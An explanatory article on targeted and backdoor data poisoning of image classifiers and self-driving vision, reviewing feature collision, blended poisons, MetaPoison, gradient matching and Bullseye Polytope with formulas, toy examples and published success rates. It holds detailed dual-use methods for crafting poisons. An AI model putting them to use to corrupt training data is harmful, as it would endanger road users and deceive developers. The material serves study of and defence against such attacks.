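# Data poisoning that makes image recognition and self-driving systems err on ordinary inputs, and its relation to attacks on preprocessing

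## What does it mean for poisoned data to cause errors on ordinary inputs?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces data poisoning back to 2006, when researchers poisoned a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Most of the research since then has been about image recognition.

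Attackers have a chance to poison large training sets because hardly anyone collects and checks one alone. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that developers build these sets by collecting material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. Makers of self-driving cars often pay outside firms to label their road images, so those firms influence what the car learns.

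An ordinary input is an image or scene that the attacker has not altered when the system classifies it, such as a clean stop sign in daylight, in front of a working camera. If a car mistakes that sign for a speed-limit sign because of poisoned data added to the training set a year earlier, inspecting the junction will not reveal the cause.

### How a photograph becomes a label

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides a car's vision into sensing, data processing, perception and output. For the stop sign, the camera produces a grid of pixels during sensing. Preprocessing comes next and covers everything done to the image before the recognition network receives it. The most common step is resizing, because a network usually expects images of one fixed size. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*,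 Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined the 21 open-source lane-detection models in a public competition and found that 20 used one of two standard resizing methods, while the last mixed two methods. Some systems also clean the image at this stage, such as by removing raindrops.

The first part of the network, a feature extractor, then turns the pixels into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, called feature space. In a well-trained network, stop signs land in one region of this space and speed-limit signs in another. The second part, a classifier, draws the boundary between the regions and labels the photograph according to which side it falls on.

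*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 poisoning papers, notes that a pixel change too faint for a person to notice can move an image a long way in feature space. Many of the subtler attacks depend on this.

A training program sets the boundary by running through a large set of labelled pictures and repeatedly adjusting the network's internal parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Whoever supplies the pictures or the labels therefore has some influence over where the boundary ends up. Developers may train the whole network from scratch, download a ready-made feature extractor and train only the classifier on their own images (a form of fine-tuning), or hand the entire job to a contractor. Training images usually go through preprocessing too, and image-scaling attacks exploit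 this by hiding one picture inside another until resizing reveals it.

### The basic measures

A poison is one training example that the attacker made or changed. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, which *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) writes as a fraction α between 0 and 1. Cinà and colleagues sort published attacks by this share and count anything up to 10 per cent as small, although 10 per cent of a million photographs is still 100,000.

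The crudest poison is an image with an obviously wrong label, such as a stop sign labeled "speed limit", which anyone who looks at it will notice. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the pixels, and the label looks right to a human checker. This attack is more realistic when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. However, many published methods permit changes large enough to visibly corrupt the image, so Goldblum and colleagues list truly clean-label attacks as an open problem.

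Two numbers describe how well an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted, but the definition of an attempt varies. For backdoors, where a planted pattern triggers the error, *Backdoor Learning* (2020) calculates the rate over all test images that carry the pattern. An attack on one chosen photograph produces only one result, so researchers have to repeat the whole attack with new targets and new poisons to calculate a rate. A 90 per cent success rate therefore means that nine in ten marked images fool the same model in a backdoor attack, but that nine in ten poisoning attempts succeeded in a single-photograph attack.

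Clean accuracy can also hide a small number of errors. If a model misclassifies one more image in a test set of 10,000, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, which no developer would notice.

### Poisoning and evasion

An evasion attack alters the input to a model that learned from clean data. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. The attack did not change the network, which reads the sign correctly without the mirror.

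Poisoning puts the fault in the network. The attacker acts once, before or during training, and does not need to be near a road. Every vehicle that runs the resulting model has the flaw.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker must poison the training data and later place a trigger in the model's input. The backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger, which is a particular pattern, object or event, is present. In a well-known early demonstration, recounted by Goldblum and colleagues, a small yellow sticker made a poisoned classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An evasion attack can also involve tampering with a sign, but it has to exploit a weakness the network already has, usually one specific to the image. A backdoor trigger works because the attacker taught the network to respond to it, so the same sticker can work on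 many signs and on any model trained on the same poisoned data.

### Two meanings of "benign"

Poisoning can affect ordinary pictures, though a newcomer could easily conclude from descriptions of backdoored models that it never does. Gupta and Passerone write that a backdoored model "behaves normally on benign inputs" and fails when the trigger is present. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) use almost the same words in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute.

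The confusion comes from the words "benign" and "clean", which tend to mean "without the trigger" in writing about backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), for example, defines clean accuracy over test samples "containing no trigger". Cinà and colleagues also refer to clean test samples, but in their discussion of targeted poisoning, these are the samples that the model gets wrong.

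It also matters that "behaves normally" describes what a backdoor attacker is aiming for. As Goldblum and colleagues explain, the model has to pass normal testing or the victim will discover the attack. Other poisoning attacks have other aims, and four cases need separating:

| What the poisoned model misreads | Example | Error on an ordinary input? |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen image | One particular photograph of a stop sign comes out as "speed limit"; other stop signs do not | Yes |
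| A whole class of images, or any scene with a naturally occurring feature | Every photograph with both a bird and a person in it comes out as "car" | Yes |
| Images in general | The model confuses signs of all kinds far more often than it should | Yes |
| Only images to which someone has added a trigger | A stop sign comes out as "speed limit" once it has a yellow sticker on it | No |

Cinà and colleagues illustrate three of these in feature space, with stop signs on one side of a boundary and speed-limit signs on the other. Indiscriminate poisoning, which is meant to lower overall accuracy, rotates the whole boundary so that many signs end up on the wrong side. Targeted poisoning, the attack on a chosen image, leaves the boundary mostly in place but bends it around a single stop sign. In a backdoor attack, ordinary signs stay on the correct side, while signs with the trigger fall in a separate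 region that the network has learned to classify as "speed limit".

The mathematics shows how close the targeted attack and the backdoor are. Cinà and colleagues write both in the same form:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(V,\theta^\star) + L(V_t,\theta^\star) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^\star = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta)$$

Here $D$ is the clean part of the training set, $D_p^{\delta}$ is the set of poisons with the attacker's changes $\delta$, and $\theta^\star$ is the network's parameters after training on both. The attacker looks for changes that keep two losses low. The first, over a set of ordinary images $V$, keeps the model accurate in general. The second, over a set of target images $V_t$, is low when the model gives those images the attacker's label. In targeted poisoning, the images in $V_t$ are untouched. A backdoor attack poses the same problem, except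 that these images carry the trigger.

Kiribuchi and colleagues, who give the example of the bird and the person, class it as a "semantic" backdoor because the trigger is a combination of things in the picture, with no added mark. The example partly conflicts with their statement that a backdoored model performs normally on benign inputs, since a holiday snapshot of someone feeding pigeons is benign in the everyday sense and the model would get it wrong. Cinà and colleagues use a similar word, "semantical", mostly for things that the attacker adds, such as sunglasses on a face. Whatever an attack is called, it can therefore cause errors on ordinary inputs only if its trigger can appear without the attacker's help.

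Traffic cones are a borderline case for this reason. Han and colleagues poisoned lane-detection models to output the wrong lane when the scene contained two cones close together, one upright and one on its side, on the adjacent lane near the boundary line. If the attacker places the cones, the scene contains an added trigger and the error belongs in the last row of the table. But if a lorry clips a row of cones at some roadworks and leaves two in that position, the attacker has altered nothing, so the same error is an error on an ordinary input, even though the network receives the same view of the road and cannot distinguish the two cases.

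Han and colleagues chose the arrangement because it is rare, and they did not find it in the common traffic datasets they inspected. An accidental activation is therefore unlikely on any given drive, though we can infer little from this about a large fleet over several years. A developer who tests a poisoned model on those datasets would also never set off the backdoor.

If a trigger is already common on roads, the attacker doesn't have to place it there, but it will also cause errors during testing, which may reveal the attack. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) describes another lane-detection attack, which uses a shapeless pattern modelled on mud. Mud is much more common on roads than cones placed in a specific pose. The more closely real splashes match the pattern, the more the attack would resemble one on ordinary scenes.

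### What the attacker has to control

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker might have. The cases above differ mainly in four of these: control over the training images, their labels, the training code, and what is in front of the camera when the trained system is used.

To change the answer on one chosen image, the attacker places some poisons in the training set. This is easy if the attacker controls the labels, since a few mislabelled examples resembling the target may be enough. Otherwise, the attacker has to craft clean-label poisons. Neither method requires altering the target image, but the attacker must know in advance which image it will be. This limits the attack on the road, because a camera on a moving car never takes quite the same photograph twice, and Cinà and colleagues warn that attacks designed for specific test images are not expected to work on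 others, even others of the same class.

An attack on a whole class, or on scenes with a natural feature, avoids this problem because the attacker does not need to know the individual pictures. The attacker only needs to control some training images, and usually their labels, and does not have to alter the scene.

Lowering accuracy on images in general tends to require poisoning much more of the training data. Cinà and colleagues observe that it also makes little sense for a dishonest contractor who controls the training code, because the customer will test the finished model and reject it. A backdoor suits that contractor far better, since the model passes the test. If the trigger is a sticker, someone also has to put it in the scene, which fits Vassilev and colleagues' description of backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The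 bird and the person don't require control of the test data, and whether the cones do depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait.

Gupta and Passerone consider poisoning harder to carry out than evasion, because it generally requires privileged access to the data or the model, whereas the mirror trick requires only a line of sight to the sign. But more attackers may have such access than this suggests. Han and colleagues consider an attacker who is a data vendor or labelling firm and who neither controls the training process nor knows which algorithm the carmaker will use.

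## How can a few correctly labelled images change the answer on one untouched photograph?

An attacker who controls the labels can add the chosen photograph to the training set with the wrong label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that this fails once someone else assigns or audits the labels. Their attack, feature collision, leaves every label correct.

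The attacker makes an image that looks like a dog to a person but lies next to one particular fish photograph in feature space. A human checker correctly labels it "dog". Training then has to put that image on the dog side of the boundary, and the fish photograph beside it may end up there too.

### Making the poison

The attacker starts with two photographs. The target $t$ is the one that the finished model should get wrong, here a fish. The base $b$ is an ordinary photograph from the class that the attacker wants as the wrong answer, here a dog. The poison $p$ is the image $x$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

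$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

The function $f$ is the feature extractor, so the first term is the squared distance in feature space between the poison and the target, which is the fish. The second term is the squared distance in pixels between the poison and the base, which is the original dog image. The number $\beta$ sets the trade-off between them. Raising it makes the changes to the dog image less visible, but may leave the poison's features far from the fish's.

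Both terms can be small at once because a photograph typically contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and the network in the main experiment reduces them to 2,048 features. Very different pictures can therefore have nearly the same features.

To make the poison, Shafahi and colleagues start with the base image and alternate two steps. First they nudge the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the target's. Then they take a weighted average of the result and the base, which undoes part of the change. They repeat this up to 1,000 times, but stop early if the poison comes within 3 units of the target in feature space, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training images.

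The attacker needs a copy of the target photograph and of the feature extractor, but not the rest of the training data. Goldblum and colleagues note that most developers who fine-tune a network start from a standard public one, so the extractor is often easy to get.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose feature space has two dimensions and the training set contains only a dog at (0, 0) and a fish at (4, 0). A maximum-margin classifier draws the straight boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, which here is the vertical line $x = 2$. The target, a fish at (3, 2) that is not in the training set, lies on the fish side of the line, so the classifier labels it correctly.

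Now add one poison at (3, 1.8) with the label "dog". It sits 0.2 units from the target. The old boundary would leave this "dog" among the fish, so it has to move. The two dogs lie on the line $y = 0.6x$, and the widest gap between them and the fish runs parallel to that line. The new boundary goes down the middle of the gap:

$$y = 0.6x - 1.2$$

The classifier now labels everything above the line as a dog. At $x = 3$ the line's height is only 0.6, so the target, at height 2, falls on the dog side. The boundary's normal (the arrow at right angles to it) has turned by about 59 degrees. The classifier still labels all three training examples correctly, and nobody has altered the target.

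The target was not in the training set, so nothing in training required the model to classify it as a fish. If it had been included with the label "fish", the boundary would have had to pass through the 0.2-unit gap between it and the poison, and the attack would have failed.

Ordinary training tends towards the maximum-margin rule, so the choice of rule is not arbitrary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that a simple linear classifier trained by gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction if a straight boundary can separate the classes. Convergence is very slow, so a real training run stops some way short of that direction, and the 59 degrees is specific to this toy example.

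A collision does not guarantee success either. If a second training fish sits at (3, 2.1), just above the target, the boundary has to pass between this fish and the poison, and it crosses $x = 3$ at a height of 1.95. The target is just above that, on what is now the fish side, so the classifier reads it correctly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, state that the poison has to be closer to the target than to the new boundary for the attack to succeed. Here it is 0.2 units from the target and only about 0.06 from the boundary.

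The attacker can get around the extra fish by using two poisons, at (2.9, 2.21) and (3.1, 1.79). Each is slightly farther from the target than the poison that failed, but the target lies exactly halfway between them. Any straight boundary that puts both poisons on the dog side therefore puts the target there too. Zhu and colleagues used this principle in their own attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons. A refinement called Bullseye Polytope places the target at the centre of the poisons.

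### One poison against a frozen network

For their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues used InceptionV3, a public network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They froze its feature extractor and trained only the last layer, on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. They targeted each of 1,099 test photographs in turn, making one poison image for it and training a new last layer from random weights.

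All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the poisoned models' median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6 per cent. Accuracy on the test photographs, which was 99.5 per cent before poisoning, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and by 0.4 at most. On a test set of this size, 0.2 points is about two photographs, and the target is presumably one of them.

The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. This is a large rotation for one image in 1,801. It is smaller than the rotation in the toy example, probably because 1,800 clean photographs held the boundary in place, compared with only two clean examples in the toy.

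#### The comparison with influence functions

Shafahi and colleagues set their 100 per cent beside the 57 per cent that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had reached on the same task with the same network. Koh and Liang did not aim for a collision. They estimated directly how a small change to one training image $z$ would alter the loss on the target $z_{\text{test}}$ after retraining:

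$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})^\top = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last factor in the formula measures how changing the pixels of $z$ changes its pull on the network's parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into the parameter shift that training would produce, allowing for how much all the other images limit it. The first factor converts the shift into a change in the loss on the target. Koh and Liang moved the pixels slightly in the direction that raised this loss most, then retrained the last layer, repeating both steps for up to 100 rounds.

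One altered training image was enough to flip the answer on 335 (57 per cent) of the 591 test photographs that the clean model got right. Two altered images were enough for 77 per cent, and ten were enough for all but one.

The two experiments differ too much for these figures to show that feature collision is almost twice as good. Koh and Liang altered images that were already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. More importantly, Koh and Liang kept their changes so small that every pixel still rounded to its original 8-bit value, so saving one of their poisons as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the attack. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their experiment with a limit of 2 brightness levels out of 255 and again had 100 per cent success. They describe this as Koh and Liang's limit, but the limit in Koh and Liang's own account is tighter.

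In a test more relevant to a moving camera, Koh and Liang took 30 photographs of the same dog in various poses and settings, and looked for a change to one training image that would raise the model's average loss over all of them. The change they found flipped the model's predictions on 16 of the 30. The training image showed both a dog and a fish, and was the one the model was least certain about. An attack of this kind can therefore affect more than one photograph, at least when the attacker has a good collection of pictures of the same subject and an ambiguous training image to alter.

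#### More weights than examples

Shafahi and colleagues warn that an attacker can't generally expect 100 per cent success. In their experiment, the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights, one for each feature, and was trained on only 1,801 examples, including the poison. Fitting the labels is like solving 1,801 equations with 2,048 unknowns. As long as no two images are identical, some set of weights satisfies every equation, even if one of the examples is strange. Training was therefore certain to put the poison on the dog side.

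If there had been far more training images than weights, the classifier might have had to misclassify a few of them, and an isolated dog among the fish would have been a likely one. Adding more classes does not necessarily help the defender, because each class adds another 2,048 weights. When Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cats to the training set, the attack still worked on all 100 targets they tried.

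The argument about weights shows only that the model will learn the poison's label. Whether the target gets the same label depends on how close it is to the poison in feature space. The attack succeeded much less often in later tests that allowed only smaller changes to the pixels.

### Why retraining every layer defeats a single poison

The attack described so far relies on the feature extractor $f$ staying the same. The attacker uses $f$ to compute the collision, and the victim trains a classifier on top of the same $f$. If the victim retrains all the layers, $f$ changes, and two images that collided before may no longer collide.

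Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small version of AlexNet, an older image network, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes. They took a network already trained on the clean pictures and retrained all of its layers for ten more passes with the poison included. The target was a plane and the base was a frog. Before retraining, the poison overlapped the plane in feature space, as intended. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs, the plane was still among the planes, and the boundary had hardly moved.

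The poison is a picture of a frog plus a faint pattern that exploits flaws in the network's early layers. Training on this picture with the label "frog" tends to correct those flaws. Once the early layers stop responding to the pattern, the network treats the picture as an ordinary frog. Developers deliberately train on such images to make networks more robust, a technique called adversarial training, so a single poison of this kind may make the victim's network slightly more robust.

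### Blending in the target

To stop the network from separating the poison from the target, Shafahi and colleagues put some of the target into the poison. Before optimising, they replaced each base with a weighted average of the two pictures:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, every pixel is 30 per cent plane and 70 per cent frog, a blend called watermarking. An earlier backdoor attack used the same technique, but its attacker also had to blend the pattern into the test image. Here the target image already contains the pattern at full strength, so it acts rather like its own trigger.

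One blended image is still not enough, so the attack uses about 50, each made from a different base image. The frogs differ in pose, colour and background, but all of them contain the same faint plane. To classify the target correctly, the network would have to learn features that separate all 50 poisons from the target while keeping the target among the other planes. A network of moderate size often can't do this. As training moves the poisons' features towards those of the other frogs, the target's features move with them and cross the boundary. The boundary itself moves by only a fraction of a degree, unlike in the frozen network, where its movement caused the error.

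With 50 poisons, 0.1 per cent of the training set, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time. Each such figure comes from 30 trials, so it could easily be off by about 9 percentage points. Success rose with the number of poisons, which Shafahi and colleagues varied from 1 to 70, and fell when they blended less of the target into the poisons. When the attack tried to get planes classified as frogs, it succeeded 53 per cent of the time on randomly chosen planes and 70 per cent of the time on the 50 planes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The higher rate on low-confidence planes fits the worked example, in which a training fish next to the target kept it from being misclassified.

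They also took a successful attack on one image of a plane and removed its components one at a time. The attack failed without the blending, without the optimisation in feature space, and when all the poisons were made from the same frog image.

The blending weakens the claim that the poisons look clean. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 30 per cent blend is often hard to notice in such tiny pictures but a 50 per cent blend is noticeable, and they concede that the frogs with planes blended into them do not always look clean. Zhu and colleagues found that feature collision could leave traces of the target even without deliberate blending. In one of their poisons, made from a picture of a hook, almost a whole fish was visible. An attacker can hide the blended copy with an image-scaling attack, so that it appears only after resizing.

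### How the method fared in later tests

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt the attack with 50 blended poisons and a similar small AlexNet, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. They ran 100 trials for each version.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% |
| Standard training, with random flips and crops of the training images | 51% |
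| No pixel of a poison may change by more than 8 levels out of 255 | 7% |
| The victim uses ResNet-18, a more modern network | 4% |
| The target appears as its mirror image | 7% |

The 92 per cent is much higher than the original 60 per cent, even though the two set-ups were meant to match. Schwarzschild and colleagues retrained for twice as many passes and drew the classes at random, which may account for some of the gap. Either way, the gap suggests that the success rate depends as much on the training recipe as on the attack.

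The flips and crops are themselves a kind of preprocessing, which developers routinely use to improve accuracy. The 51 per cent result also involved a different training algorithm from the original. But with the original algorithm, the flips and crops reduced the attack's success rate to 42 per cent, so they and a standard rescaling of pixel values probably caused most of the drop.

Flipping the photograph into its mirror image made most of the attacks fail, though this is a very mild change compared with seeing a sign from another distance, in the rain or half behind a van. Of the results here, this one most strongly suggests that attacking a car this way would be difficult. Koh and Liang's attack looks more successful because it worked on 16 of 30 photographs, but they optimised it over all 30 from the start.

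Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested the more favourable case, a frozen extractor, using different data for the extractor and the last layer, as in real fine-tuning. They limited pixel changes to 8 levels and used 25 poisons among 2,500 images. Feature collision succeeded 22 per cent of the time. The last layer could fit 99.98 per cent of its training images when they were clean, so the attack probably didn't fail mainly because the layer lacked the capacity to learn the poisons. Success rose to 59 per cent with 100 poisons and 93 per cent with 250, which is as many images as the training set had in each class. When the victims trained whole networks from random weights, the average success rate was about 1 per cent, though later attacks designed for that setting do much better.

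Feature collision also succeeds more often when the attacker is allowed larger pixel changes. In *SAGE*, a paper on cleaning poisoned data, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested it against frozen extractors with 500 poisons. The attack succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with a limit of 8 levels, 25 per cent with 16 and 35 per cent with 22. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent under the same conditions, so results for feature collision now understate what an attacker can do to a frozen network.

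These are all averages, and success varies widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by how consistently networks got them right while training on clean data, then attacked the images at both ends of the ranking. They left out any that those networks still got wrong when training ended. Against a frozen network, feature collision succeeded on 28.4 per cent of the least consistent images and 1.2 per cent of the most consistent. An attacker who needs a particular clear picture of a stop sign to be misread has much worse odds than one who can choose an easy target.

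## How often does this work when the whole network is trained?

When a victim trains the whole network from random weights, the attacker has no fixed feature space to target, and feature collision almost always fails. The attacks that succeed in this setting start from the result the attacker wants after training and work backward to choose the pixels of the poisoned images.

### One problem inside another

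Targeted poisoning is a two-level problem because the attacker must search for pixel changes whose effect depends on the victim's whole training run. In the attacks below, the labels stay correct and each pixel can change only slightly, usually by at most 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255.

To decide whether to brighten or darken a pixel in a poisoned image, the attacker needs to know how the change would affect the network at the end of training. Calculating this exactly requires tracing the pixel's influence through every training step, and numerical errors grow along the way. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of steps at about 100,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the images, so an exact answer for one training run would be wrong for the next. An earlier team traced between 60 and 200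 steps, could not poison deep networks this way, and concluded that such networks resist poisoning better than simpler models.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who changes training labels instead of pixels. It proves that, even for a model as simple as a linear classifier, finding the smallest number of label changes that can flip the prediction for one test point is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But an attacker rarely needs the smallest number. In a set of handwritten digits, the paper's tool found a 0 that a linear classifier could classify as a 4 after two label changes among thousands of training points.

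### MetaPoison: two steps of training

Huang and colleagues replace the full training run with two ordinary training steps, which they run on a partly trained network using data that includes the poisons. They then measure the loss on the target with the wrong label, calculate how each poison pixel affected that loss, and adjust the pixels. They do this 60 times in all.

Poisons made with a single network fail on others, so the attack averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. Between adjustments to the poisons, each network trains for one more pass through the data. When a network's training schedule ends, it restarts from new random weights.

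Two training steps are too few to flip the target's label. In a test with poisoned frog images and a plane as the target, the average loss while making the poisons never fell low enough for the label to flip. But models fully trained on these poisons often misclassified the plane, because the same small push toward the wrong label recurred throughout training.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, 1 per cent of the training set. Huang and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 8 levels plus a slight shift in colour. Success rates ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, depending on the network and the pair of classes, while feature collision never succeeded. Victims did not use random flips and crops by default, and adding them lowered the success rate only moderately. When the victim instead retrained every layer of an already trained network, about 25 poisoned images were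 enough for 100 per cent success.

The attacker doesn't have to get every poison into the training set. In one test, 500 poisons drawn at random from a batch of 5,000 worked better than a complete batch of 500.

Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a commercial service that trained image classifiers on customers' data without revealing the network or the training method. They made the poisons on a small network of their own, then had the service train 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With a budget of 0.5 per cent, the attack succeeded slightly more than 15 per cent of the time, or in only a handful of models.

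### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Their own attack, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

At each training step, the victim's program computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. If the target were in the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would keep pulling the network towards the wrong answer. Since the attacker can't put it there, the attack alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. It does this by minimising

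$$B = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient for the wrongly labelled target and $g_p$ is the sum of the poisons' gradients. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so $B$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

If a network has only two parameters, with $g_t = (3, 4)$ and $g_p = (4, 3)$, the cosine is 24/25, so $B = 0.04$. A training step of size 0.01 on the poisons moves the parameters by (−0.04, −0.03). The loss on the wrongly labelled target changes by about 3 × (−0.04) + 4 × (−0.03) = −0.24. The victim has trained only on correctly labelled images, but the network is now slightly closer to misclassifying the target.

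Geiping and colleagues proved that if the angle between the training gradient and the target's gradient stays below 90 degrees by some margin, and the steps are small enough, the target's loss, computed with the wrong label, falls at every step until it levels off. That may happen before the network misclassifies the target. The attacker matches the gradients for only one network, already trained on clean data, so nothing guarantees that they will stay aligned while someone else trains a new one. When Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned data, the average alignment stayed favourable throughout, whereas with clean data it turned unfavourable after the early phase.

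An attacker who knows roughly what the victim's preprocessing does can allow for it. Geiping and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of the training images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16 levels. It always succeeded when the victim trained without random flips and crops, but only 32.5 per cent of the time when the victim used them. When the researchers also applied random flips and crops while making the poisons, success against victims who used them rose to 91 per cent. Each figure comes from only ten targets, with eight victim networks per target, but the differences are large.

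In a separate comparison on ResNet-18 under the same limits, gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time and MetaPoison 42.5 per cent.

On ImageNet, changing 0.05 per cent of the images by at most 8 levels fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80 per cent of cases. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and gradient matching takes all its poisons from the class of the wrong label, so the attacker altered about half of that class. In several other ImageNet tests, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1 per cent of the images, which is practically the whole class. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that an attacker who controlled a tenth of one ImageNet class would have only 0.01 per cent of the data.

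Geiping and colleagues also tested Google's service, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training images with more visible changes of up to 32 levels. They wanted the model to label one target image, of an otter, as a Labrador, and had the service train on the poisoned ImageNet data five times. "Labrador" was the model's first choice in one run and among its top five in all five. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate well. Together with the MetaPoison test, the results suggest that these attacks can work on a commercial system that the attacker can't inspect, but much less reliably than in the laboratory.

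### Bullseye Polytope and fine-tuned networks

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, designed their attack for victims who fine-tune an existing network. It improves on Convex Polytope, the attack by Zhu and colleagues that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. Convex Polytope stops improving the poisons once the target is just inside the ring, so a small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's can put it outside again. Bullseye Polytope makes the average of the $k$ poisons' features match those of the target $x_t$:

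$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_k}\; \frac{\big\lVert f(x_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(p_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert f(x_t)\rVert^2}$$

In practice, the attack averages this quantity over several feature extractors $f$, because the attacker may not have the victim's.

Aghakhani and colleagues first tested victims who kept the extractor frozen and trained a new last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time with five poisons among the 500 images and 57.75 per cent with ten, and each poison was changed by up to about 25 levels. The attacker had the images used to train the victims' extractors, but not the extractors themselves. When the attacker had none of those images, the success rate fell to between 20 and 25 per cent.

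Fine-tuning every layer shifts the feature space during training, so the attack matches features at several layers at once. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on photographs of cars. Using one photograph of each car, the attack succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for Convex Polytope.

They also tested whether the attack still works when the camera moves and sees the car from a new angle. With five photographs of a car from different sides as targets, and still only five poisons, the frozen-extractor attack made the model misread about half of the photographs from other angles, 16 percentage points more than with one target photograph. This result is more worrying for road systems than the mirror-image test, which most feature-collision attacks failed. But the photographs show the same cars at successive angles of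 rotation, so distance and weather probably varied far less than they would on a road.

### Retests under common conditions

These success rates are hard to compare because they come from different networks, training sets and pixel limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested several attacks under shared conditions and found that some assumptions mattered a great deal.

Flips and crops weakened Convex Polytope even more than they weakened feature collision. In the retest, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 88 to 37 per cent when the victim used them. Switching the training algorithm from Adam to stochastic gradient descent, the more common choice for image networks, lowered the rate further to 12 per cent (the main text of the paper gives 19). Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are significantly harder to poison, but feature collision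 did slightly better after the switch, so their results don't support this as a general rule.

Training set size also mattered, even when poisons stayed at 1 per cent of the images. As the set grew from 500 images to 50,000, feature collision's success rate rose from 46 to 78 per cent, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100 to 26 per cent. The percentage of poisoned images is therefore a poor basis for comparing experiments on training sets of different sizes.

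In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues limited pixel changes to 8 levels and trained every victim model with flips, crops and stochastic gradient descent. The first two columns below show results for a frozen feature extractor and CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Attacker has the victim's extractor | Attacker has a different extractor | Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch, TinyImageNet |
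|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

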